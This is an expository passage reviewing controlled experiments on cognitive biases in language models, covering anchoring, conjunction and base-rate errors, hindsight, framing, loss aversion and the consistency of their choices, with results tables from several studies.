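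An operator can restore either method by refitting it on recent cases from the new population. With conformal prediction, the operator can also set a separate cut-off for each group whose coverage matters, such as large payments. At 90% coverage this takes at least nine labelled cases per group, and many more for a stable cut-off. The labels have to come from the same kind of cases as the decisions. A lender can't collect labels for applicants it refuses, so it can't use either method to measure how reliable its refusals are.

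## Controlled experiments on estimates and probabilities

In a controlled experiment, researchers look for the cause of a wrong estimate by asking a model the same question twice, changing one feature that should make no difference, and comparing the answers. They don't need to know the right answer, because an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, should not change an estimate, right or wrong.

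This paired design suits language models better than people. Someone who has answered the first version remembers it, so psychologists usually give the two versions to different groups. A language model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one. But its answers are partly random, so experimenters often repeat each version many times and compare the typical answers.

### The anchoring index

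To test anchoring, experimenters put a high number in one version and a low number in the other. The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman used with people in 1995, divides the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the answers, and an index of 1 means the median answers were as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchors were 65 and 10 and the median answers were 45 and 25, so the index was 20/55, or 0.36.

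A moderate index can change a decision. Suppose a purchasing program estimates a supplier's reliability, and its prompt happens to contain an order number, either 99 or 80. With an index of 0.5, the two estimates differ by 9.5 points, for example 96.5% and 87%. If the program orders an inspection whenever its estimate is below 95%, it skips the inspection at 96.5% and orders one at 87%, even though the evidence about the supplier is the same.

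### How strongly anchors pull

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In sixty of them, the model first answers whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gives its own figure. The other forty put an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

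Most models answered each version of a question 100 times. The researchers counted a two-step question as showing anchoring if the shift in answers was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. The wheel-of-fortune experiment would not have met this standard. For the slot-machine questions, they compared answers with and without the anchor and required a statistically significant shift and an average change of more than 20%.

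| Model (2024 and 2025) | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

People usually have an anchoring index between 0.4 and 0.6, so the larger models were less anchored than people on the two-step questions. The indices are probably a little too high because the researchers ignored the sign of each one, so answers that moved away from the anchor or varied by chance raised the average.

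The two reasoning models had the lowest indices. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found reasoning models less prone to anchoring, in simulated price negotiations where the seller tried to anchor the buyer. But reasoning models differ from other models in other ways too. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning and found that more of it did not reduce anchoring.

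Anchors also affect models that grade other systems' work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest drop, 0.71 points. The added text also presented the work as a revision, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop. Whatever the cause, averaging the earlier score with the new one would count part of the earlier grader's opinion twice.

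### Confidence and accuracy

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied which answers an anchor can change. They tested six Llama and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50 factual questions. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, with nine possible answers from 64 to 79. The prompt began with "The slot machine stopped on 64", "The slot machine stopped on 79" or neither sentence.

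The researchers read off the probability of each possible answer and measured how much probability the anchor moved. If an anchor raises the probability of one answer from 20% to 40% and lowers that of another from 50% to 30%, it has moved 20 percentage points, or 0.2. This measure, called the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes.

Models moved less toward the anchor when they were more confident, meaning that they gave their top answer a higher probability before seeing any anchor. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with about 0.04 less movement. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for confidence. A model that was confident in a wrong age resisted the anchor as much as one that was equally confident in the right age, so an operator can't treat resistance to anchors as a sign that an answer is correct.

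Some of this link may be arithmetic. If an anchor divides the odds of the favourite answer by three, a probability of 50% falls to 25%, but one of 95% falls only to 86%. The same change in odds therefore lowers the probability less when the model starts out confident.

High anchors had a stronger effect than low ones. In the models trained to follow instructions, high anchors shifted the estimate towards the anchor in 78–86% of cases, but low anchors did so in only 50–64%, not far from chance. Much of the movement after a low anchor may therefore have been a reaction to an odd opening sentence rather than to the number in it.

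### When the anchor is information

An estimate should move towards a number that carries information. Suppose a program values a used lorry at 20,000, with a typical error of 2,000, and an independent appraiser with the same typical error says 24,000. The best combined estimate is 22,000. If the appraiser had said 16,000, it would have been 18,000. The index is the difference between the two combined estimates divided by the difference between the two appraisals, or 4,000/8,000 = 0.5. This is as high as in experiments on people, even though the program has made no mistake. If the program's own typical error were only 200, the appraiser's figure should get about 1% of the weight.

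Many published experiments use anchors that fall between informative and random. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), gave GPT models facts or expert opinions as hints and found that anchoring persisted even in the stronger models. But a relevant fact or an expert's opinion is often a good guide, so following it is weak evidence of bias. Even the two-step question is a doubtful case, because someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords may seem to suggest that 2,500 is a reasonable guess.

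Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from 2025 and found that the anchor had no effect on the model's estimates of real quantities it knew but almost entirely determined its estimates of invented ones. Bose points out that one would also expect a rational estimator with no other information to rely almost entirely on the anchor.

Experiments can separate bias from sensible use of evidence by varying where the number comes from. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) went further by presenting identical numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source.

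Jhang tested six model configurations in October and November 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and at high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its reasoning mode off. Jhang published the hypotheses and the smallest effects that would count as important (5 percentage points for most measures of probability) before collecting the main data.

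The anchoring test had 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, so one was always about 2.25 times the other. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, which compares ratios instead of differences:

index = ln(answer after high anchor/answer after low anchor)/ln(high anchor/low anchor).

With random numbers as anchors, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946. Its answers after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times its answers after the low one, so it nearly copied the random numbers. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

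Those figures are low partly because the models could already answer many of the questions. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini configurations could answer so many that Jhang dropped anchoring from the confirmatory tests of those models. Bose's result for gpt-oss-120b shows that an anchor can have no effect on a model's answer to a familiar question but almost completely determine the same model's answer to an unfamiliar one. A near-zero index on facts a model can recall is therefore poor evidence of how an anchor would affect its forecasts or valuations, where the answer isn't in its training data.

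Jhang also tested whether labels and advice affect a judgement about which of two everyday options is better for someone. When the prompt stated that the label was random, calling an option the status quo or the default had no confirmed effect in any configuration. A recommendation from an adviser who had studied the person's circumstances had a large effect. This is roughly how a rational judge would treat the two kinds of cue.

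### Conjunctions

Breaking the conjunction rule can guarantee a loss. Suppose a program gives "impostor with a forged passport" a probability of 6% and "impostor" only 4%. If it trades at those probabilities, it will pay 6 for a ticket that pays 100 if the traveller is an impostor with a forged passport, and accept 4 for a ticket that pays 100 if the traveller is any kind of impostor. It loses 2 on the trades and can never win it back, because whenever the ticket it bought pays out, it owes the same amount on the ticket it sold.

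Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, made this mistake on the classic Linda problem, as people often do. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) summarises later work in which GPT-3.5 still often broke the probability rules for conjunctions and disjunctions, while GPT-4 did so less often.

Imannezhad and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a harder test, in which it had to give numerical probabilities instead of choosing between two statements. The questions came from a study conducted shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, in which people judged how likely Biden or Trump was to win particular states and pairs of states. In November 2025, the researchers put these questions to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, using 553 personas that matched the original participants' age, gender, education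 and region.

GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, while people's often did not. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the people were forecasting an undecided election and GPT-5 answered five years after the result. GPT-5 was also playing the part of people who make such errors, which may have raised its error rate.

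Random error alone can cause violations of the conjunction rule. Suppose an estimator's underlying probabilities are 45% for one event and 40% for that event together with another. If each stated number has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimator will rate the conjunction as more likely than the single event about 24% of the time. A violation rate of 18.8% therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 judges by resemblance, as people seem to do in the Linda problem.

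GPT-5 sometimes rated two events together as more probable than the less likely one, but never as more probable than the more likely one. Random errors would be expected to produce some of these double violations when the two probabilities are close, but averaging the probabilities would not. If one event has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, the average is 50%, which is too high for the conjunction but still below 80%. Imannezhad and colleagues found that the pattern fitted early "quantum" models of human judgement, which also rule out double violations, better than later versions that include random error.

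Jhang wrote new character sketches for the 2026 models. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird he sees. The model estimates the probability that he is a long-haul truck driver and belongs to a birdwatching club, as well as the probability of each part alone. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the combination 2%. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort rated such combinations below the less likely part, consistent with the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts.

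The layout of the questions still affected the estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini configurations rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to its less likely part, when they judged each statement in a separate conversation than when they judged all the statements together. This difference was below the 5 points that Jhang had set as the threshold for an important effect. Seeing the statements side by side probably makes the rule easier to follow, although the design can't isolate that cause. Software that requests one probability at a time prevents the model from comparing the statements this way.

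### Base rates in tables and in prose

Jhang's base-rate test used the checkpoint alarm's detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 10%, with a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. Bayes' rule gives posteriors of 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, respectively. A second set of problems used a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Jhang measured how much the model's answer changed with the base rate, as a slope with both in log-odds. The correct slope is 1, and an estimator that ignored the base rate completely would answer 90% all three times and have a slope of 0. When the prompts presented the numbers in a structured form, all six configurations had slopes close to 1 and very small errors. Even Qwen3-8B, which almost copied random anchors, solved these problems. So little error remained that Jhang withdrew all the planned base-rate hypotheses.

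The errors returned when Jhang wrote problems of this kind as stories. The next table gives the average distance from the correct probability, in percentage points, over eight stories and five answer scales. For the last column, the model had to fill in separate lines for the prior, the shift due to the evidence and the final estimate.

| Model | One answer | Five weighted estimates | Three-line template |
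|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 23.3 | 27.5 |

Size doesn't explain the gap, because Nemotron is about as large as gpt-oss-120b. The four models with large errors all ran without a reasoning mode, while gpt-oss-120b had one. More than the wording changed from the earlier test. Jhang reached Qwen3-8B through a different service and asked for answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13. Those scales can't be the main problem, because Qwen3-8B's single answers were off by 37 points on the ordinary 0 to 100 scale.

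Qwen3-8B often repeated a number from the story. On the scale from 0 to 100, 14 of its 32 answers matched the base rate, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Copying the detection rate looks the same as base-rate neglect, while copying the base rate produces the opposite error, ignoring the evidence. Both errors may come from copying a number instead of calculating.

Preventing the copying did not make the answers better. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6, 31% of answers on the ordinary scale contained a percentage copied from the problem. With a scale from 0 to 13, this fell to under 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points. Asking the same four models to write out the calculation worked much better, cutting their average error from 5.05 points to 0.76 on another set of problems.

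Writing out the calculation also removed a framing effect. The models had to combine the rates for two groups into an overall chance of success. Half the prompts gave success rates and half gave failure rates, which contain the same information. The models' answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average when they answered directly, and were identical when they wrote out the calculation.

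### A double standard about base rates

In October 2026 the Polish technology site Chip reported that language models criticise people for Bayesian reasoning that the models use themselves (Mielnik, 2026, *Uprzedzony jak… AI?*). The report explains the error with the example of a patient who tests positive and forgets how rare the disease is. That example describes base-rate neglect, which is not what the underlying study found.

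In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o (from 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from early 2025) on problems in which a man and a woman hold different jobs, such as doctor and nurse or pilot and flight attendant. The models had to estimate, for example, how likely it was that the man had performed an operation, given that one of the two had. Both models used the base rates about as well as people did, though more rigidly. They almost always assumed that a nurse could not have performed the operation.

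The models then judged a "person X" who had also concluded that the man was more likely to be the surgeon. On a seven-point scale of fairness, people gave X about 3, GPT-4o usually gave 2, and Claude gave the lowest possible rating. When the models could share money with X, Claude gave nothing if X thought the man was more likely to be the surgeon and half if X thought the chances were equal. GPT-4o gave half in both cases.

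This is evidence that the models handle base rates well, since their own estimates followed Bayes' rule. The harsh ratings don't necessarily contradict those estimates, because someone can believe that a statistic is accurate and also that it is unfair to judge an individual by it. But if such a model grades forecasts, it may mark down a correct probability for touching on a stereotype.

### Hindsight

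Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff described it in people in 1975. A model that reviews a loan officer's decision after the borrower has defaulted could make the same mistake and conclude that the officer should have predicted the default.

Jhang used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The model first forecast an outcome's probability. In a fresh conversation, Jhang then revealed what had happened and instructed the model to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. A model with human-like hindsight bias would give a higher probability the second time.

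When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini configurations gave lower estimates than in their own forecasts. The drop for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 1.9 points at low reasoning effort and 4.0 points at high effort. This looks like overcorrection, though Jhang couldn't rule out other causes, such as the wording or the models' familiarity with these published situations. Without the instruction, the estimates rose by 3.9 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 in Gemini at high effort. These models erred in the opposite direction from people, so their errors could not have been predicted from human hindsight bias. The result may not carry over to other material, because Matsuura and colleagues found shifts consistent with ordinary hindsight bias in 2026 when models read the timelines of medical cases.

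### Five estimates instead of one

People can often improve an estimate by guessing again and averaging the guesses, because some of their errors cancel. Jhang tested a version of this on models, using a prompt for five estimates, each with a weight, and a program that calculated the weighted average. The model wrote all five in one response, so later estimates could depend on earlier ones.

| Measure | Model | Change with five estimates | Result |
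|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of random anchors (index) | Qwen3-8B | 0.946 to 0.338 | Better |
| Pull of random anchors (index) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 to 0.197 | Worse |
| Error after learning the outcome | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −4.2 points | Better |
| Error after learning the outcome | gpt-oss-120b | +10.7 points | Worse |
| Error on structured base-rate problems | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +1.0 point | Worse |
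| Error on structured base-rate problems | Qwen3-8B | +0.6 points | Worse |

The middle two rows come from a prompt that revealed an outcome had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for several estimates encourages lower numbers here, and any estimate below 100% lowers the average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still came closer to 100% with five estimates than with one.

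Jhang had planned 45 tests across five of the configurations, some on the biases and some on the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error after it was given the outcome was clearly larger than the size set beforehand as important.

A later experiment traced part of the harm to the request for weights. On Bayesian problems, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6 had an average error of 7.8 points when they gave several estimates without weights, and 10.5 points when they also had to supply weights. When Jhang averaged the estimates from the weighted responses equally, the error changed by only 0.05 points. The weights themselves therefore added almost no error, but asking for them had led the models to write worse estimates.

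Asking for coherent answers can backfire in a similar way. For questions with three options, of which exactly one was true, Jhang asked the four models for probabilities that added up to 100%. The average error was 8.7 points, compared with 7.4 when the prompt left out that requirement and a program rescaled the answers afterwards. The models did not clearly get better at picking the right option.

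### Have the models read the answers?

Training data contain the Linda problem, the wheel of fortune experiment and long discussions of both. A model tested on these problems may repeat the typical human answer from the published results or the right answer from the published explanations. In either case, its answer would reveal little about how it would handle a new problem.

Bose tested this with Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant speaks. Each model answered a textbook version and a version with invented symbols. In the condition where the prompt named the experiment and told the model that it valued group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, followed the group in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of trials with symbols. This is what one would expect if it was recalling the experiment. The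 figures for gpt-oss-120b were 97% and 86%, so recall of the textbook version explains much less of its behaviour.

The evidence on anchoring goes against the objection that models are imitating published results. gpt-oss-120b showed a stronger effect on invented questions than on familiar ones, and imitation should have produced the opposite. Valencia-Clavijo, in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), also used new questions and anchor pairs, and found that most of the effects in six open models still went in the same direction as in humans. Researchers have since begun to trace anchoring to particular pathways inside models, as in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026).

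The objection is stronger for the early results on conjunctions. In 2024 Chadimová and colleagues replaced the suggestive words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless codes, and models broke the conjunction rule less often. This is consistent with models recalling the puzzle, but also with models judging by resemblance, since the codes leave nothing for the description to resemble. The near-perfect base-rate answers in Jhang's 2026 study can't come from memory of a particular puzzle, because Jhang wrote the scenarios for the study. The models' training data certainly included Bayes' rule, but it is not a flaw for them to apply a rule they learned in training.

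### How much hangs on the wording

Small changes of wording can produce or remove an effect. In Bose's conformity test without a persona, gpt-oss-120b never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the group in 83% of textbook trials, sometimes after writing down the correct length. An experimenter who used only the second prompt would have reported that the model was strongly conformist. Naming the experiment made no such difference to anchoring.

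Bose also describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. Pagliaro separated the random variation between answers to the same prompt from the variation between different wordings of it. For most biases, wording contributed more to the uncertainty, and many effects that looked significant across individual answers were no longer significant across wordings.

Suppose an experimenter tries five wordings of an anchoring question and finds shifts of +12, +8, +1, −3 and −4 points. The average is 2.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the data are compatible with no anchoring. Collecting a thousand answers to each wording would measure each shift precisely but leave the standard error at about 3.1, because only more wordings can reduce it. If the experimenter had collected a thousand answers to the first wording alone, they would have reported a bias of 12 points.

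## Controlled experiments on risky choices

A model can have the correct probability for every outcome in a problem and still choose irrationally, because expected utility theory also requires its choices to be consistent with one another. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 pair of questions isolates this error. Both offer a choice between ending up $1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but the first describes the options as gains and the second as losses. Most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

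Let *u* be the value the person places on each final amount. Preferring the sure option in the first question means that

*u*(1,500) > ½*u*(1,000) + ½*u*(2,000).

Preferring the gamble in the second question implies the opposite, so no *u* fits both choices. Someone who dislikes risk could take the sure option both times, and someone who likes it could gamble both times. Someone who is exactly indifferent may switch, but their switches should not depend on the wording.

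A trader could exploit the usual human pattern with what economists call a money pump. Someone who holds the gamble would pay $1 to swap it for the sure amount when the options are described as gains, then pay another $1 to swap back when the same options are described as losses. They would end up with the original gamble and $2 less, and the trader could start again.

### Better beliefs, more human choices

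Bini and colleagues gave this pair and fifteen other classic questions to twelve models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Six questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs, and each model answered each question 100 times. For the 1979 pair, the researchers counted a response as rational only if the model chose the sure option both times, although choosing the gamble both times is also consistent with expected utility theory.

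Each prompt contained both halves of the pair, so a model could have noticed that the outcomes matched. In all 100 trials, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro still reversed their choice, as people do. Llama 3 70B took the sure option every time. For each model, the table gives the number of questions on which most answers were of the type shown.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
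|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs and more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions correctly, and Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to only one preference question. Across the four model families, the newer large models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors on belief questions, but 23 points less often on preference questions.

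Two tasks closer to finance gave similar results. Smaller models forecasting the next value in a series overestimated how long past movements would persist, as people do, while larger models were about right. But the larger models made the same error when they forecast five steps ahead. When models decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart, visually striking price movements generally influenced larger models more than smaller ones.

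Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further gain. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes they describe, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

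Bini and colleagues conjecture, without testing either idea, that training on human feedback moves a model's choices closer to human preferences, while more data and computing power help it find correct statistical answers. The published literature could also produce this split, because discussions of the belief questions usually explain the right answer, while discussions of the 1979 pair mostly describe what people choose. The harm done by the summary fits this explanation.

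*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared open Qwen and Olmo models at successive stages of training and found some evidence against the feedback conjecture. Training on preferred answers had no systematic effect on risky choices, while models trained for mathematical reasoning came much closer to maximising the expected payoff. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the larger models that Bini and colleagues tested.

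### Thirty biases in office decisions

Classic puzzles are a narrow sample of the choices that people give to models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. For each bias, the researchers wrote two nearly identical templates that differed in a feature meant to trigger it. GPT-4o then filled in the details, such as a marketing manager's budget for a new telephone package. It produced five versions for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 tests in total. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

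The model answered each version on a scale, for example from 0% to 100% of a budget. In most tests, the score was the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it was positive if the answer shifted in the direction of the human bias. On average, models scored 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. All 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and more capable models were not clearly less biased.

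The scores are hard to compare because shifts of the same size can score differently. A shift from 10% to 20% of a budget scores 0.5, while a shift from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. Ignoring the sign also makes noise look like bias. A program that answered at random averaged about 0 on each bias, but its mean absolute score was 0.54, higher than any model's.

Tests of "loss aversion" can also measure different behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 for loss aversion in this benchmark, but it gave the loss-averse answer to Bini and colleagues' question 88% of the time. Neither figure alone is enough to conclude whether the model is loss-averse.

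### Framing in newer models

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a safe plan and a risky one. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk. The safe plan saves 200 for certain, and the risky plan has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the safe plan as one in which 400 people die for certain. Two of the four scenarios gave the chance of success as a range from 10% to 50%.

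The six models were from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first. In some conditions they could first open cards with more information about the plans, such as their costs and side effects. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models chose the safe plan under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
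| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The first column is strong evidence of framing, because each scenario appeared in both wordings with the same facts. The effect of the cards is less clear. Most cards contained reasons to prefer the safe plan, which the models already chose at least 83% of the time under gain wording. Such reasons would therefore narrow the gap between the two wordings, even if the wording still influenced the model. The prompt format also changed when cards became available.

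Reasoning models did much better in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, who gave 20 models and 360 people a small set of choices between gambles. The wording hardly affected GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-payoff maximiser. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers classed as conversational models. These models were also more sensitive to framing than people were, so their errors were not simply copies of human ones.

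However, wording affected reasoning models when they gave advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether somebody should, for example, begin a treatment or make an investment. One version of each question gave the chance of success and the other the chance of not succeeding. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answers changed between versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

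Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain", when the prompt gave the chance of success, to "no", when it gave the chance of failure. This change could lead a patient to abandon the idea instead of asking a doctor for more information.

The type of question may explain why GPT-5 changed its advice so often while GPT-5.1 barely reacted to framing in the gambles. In those gambles, one option had the higher expected payoff, so a model that did the arithmetic would reach the same answer under either wording. The answer to a treatment question depends on how much weight the model gives to success and failure, which wording can more easily influence.

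### Losses and sunk costs

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers measure it with a parameter, *λ*, which is 1 if losses and gains count equally. The standard estimate for people is 2.25. Leaving other influences aside, someone with that value would bet on a coin flip to win £10 only if they stood to lose less than £4.44.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated loss aversion (*λ*) for nine models choosing between gambles and sure amounts, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The values ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, which would put the largest acceptable loss against a £10 gain between £6.29 and £11.36. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o-mini gambled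 54% of the time when the gamble had the lower expected value.

When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount, which is ordinary risk aversion and consistent with expected utility theory. Loss aversion violates expected utility theory when a different description of the starting point changes the choice even though the final wealth is the same, as in the 1979 pair.

The sunk-cost effect would do the most harm in an agent that works over many steps, because every failed attempt adds to what it has spent. Suppose a software agent pays 5 for each attempt at a repair, with a 10% chance of a fix worth 40. Another attempt has an expected return of 4, which is less than its price, so the agent should stop whether it has spent nothing or 100. If earlier failures suggest the fault is harder to fix than it seemed, the case for stopping is stronger. A fair test therefore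 has to vary past spending without changing the chance of success.

Huang and colleagues cite the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues as evidence that models recommend continuing with failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs. The benchmark's results suggest this tendency is weak. The effect, which the benchmark calls escalation of commitment, ranks 21st of the 30 biases, far below framing and loss aversion.

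Agents also carry a record of earlier steps, and the form of that record can change their choices. Ge and colleagues presented some gambles as lists of past results, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing, instead of stating the probabilities. This greatly changed the choices of the conversational models but had little effect on those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano still showed little loss aversion when the prompt included their own earlier answers. Earlier choices did not affect later options in either experiment, whereas they would in a real project.

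### Do the choices fit any single goal?

Revealed-preference tests look for contradictions in a set of choices without assuming what the chooser wants. Suppose a purchasing program has a budget of 10 to spend on goods A and B. When A costs 1 and B costs 2, it buys two of A and four of B. When the prices are swapped, it buys four of A and two of B. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8. Each purchase therefore implies that the program prefers the basket it bought to the other one, so the two purchases contradict each other.

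Economists measure the size of such a contradiction by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. The index here is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only when the budgets fall below 8. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the theorem behind the test. If a set of purchases contains no such contradictions, even through a chain of comparisons, then some utility function could have produced all the purchases.

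Andrews recounts that in 2023 Chen and colleagues found an average index above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than for people. Their tests had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were few chances for choices to contradict each other. Harder tests have found more errors. According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory, but fewer when models reasoned at greater length.

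Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models consistently chose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Their choices also contained few or no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They scored between 0.86 and 1 on an index where 1 means no cycles.

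Irrelevant options had more influence. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse should not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, but it did in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, GPT-4o 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.50. The effect seldom reversed a clear preference, so it matters mainly when two options are close. A supplier who knew about it could list a poor offer to make a similar but better one look more attractive.

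Models were less consistent when the options had no numbers attached. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models chose between moral principles in short stories that varied in severity and order. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of 12 sets.

### Biases that run the other way

Two of the 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark were strongly reversed in the models. People tend to prefer leaving things as they are (status-quo bias) and to sell investments that have risen while keeping those that have fallen (the disposition effect). On average, the models preferred change in both tests. Kraishan also found several choice biases that were the reverse of those seen in people.

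A program that drops a supplier merely because it is the current one breaks the same rule as a program that keeps it for that reason, but the two errors need different remedies. An operator who expected the model to favor the current supplier, as people tend to, might tell it to look harder at the alternatives, which would make unnecessary switching worse.

Marks and Vollberg also asked nine models to rate how each outcome would feel. Eight rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and rated large losses only about half as strongly. This difference from people is not an error in itself, because no rule of rational choice specifies how strongly a gain should feel.

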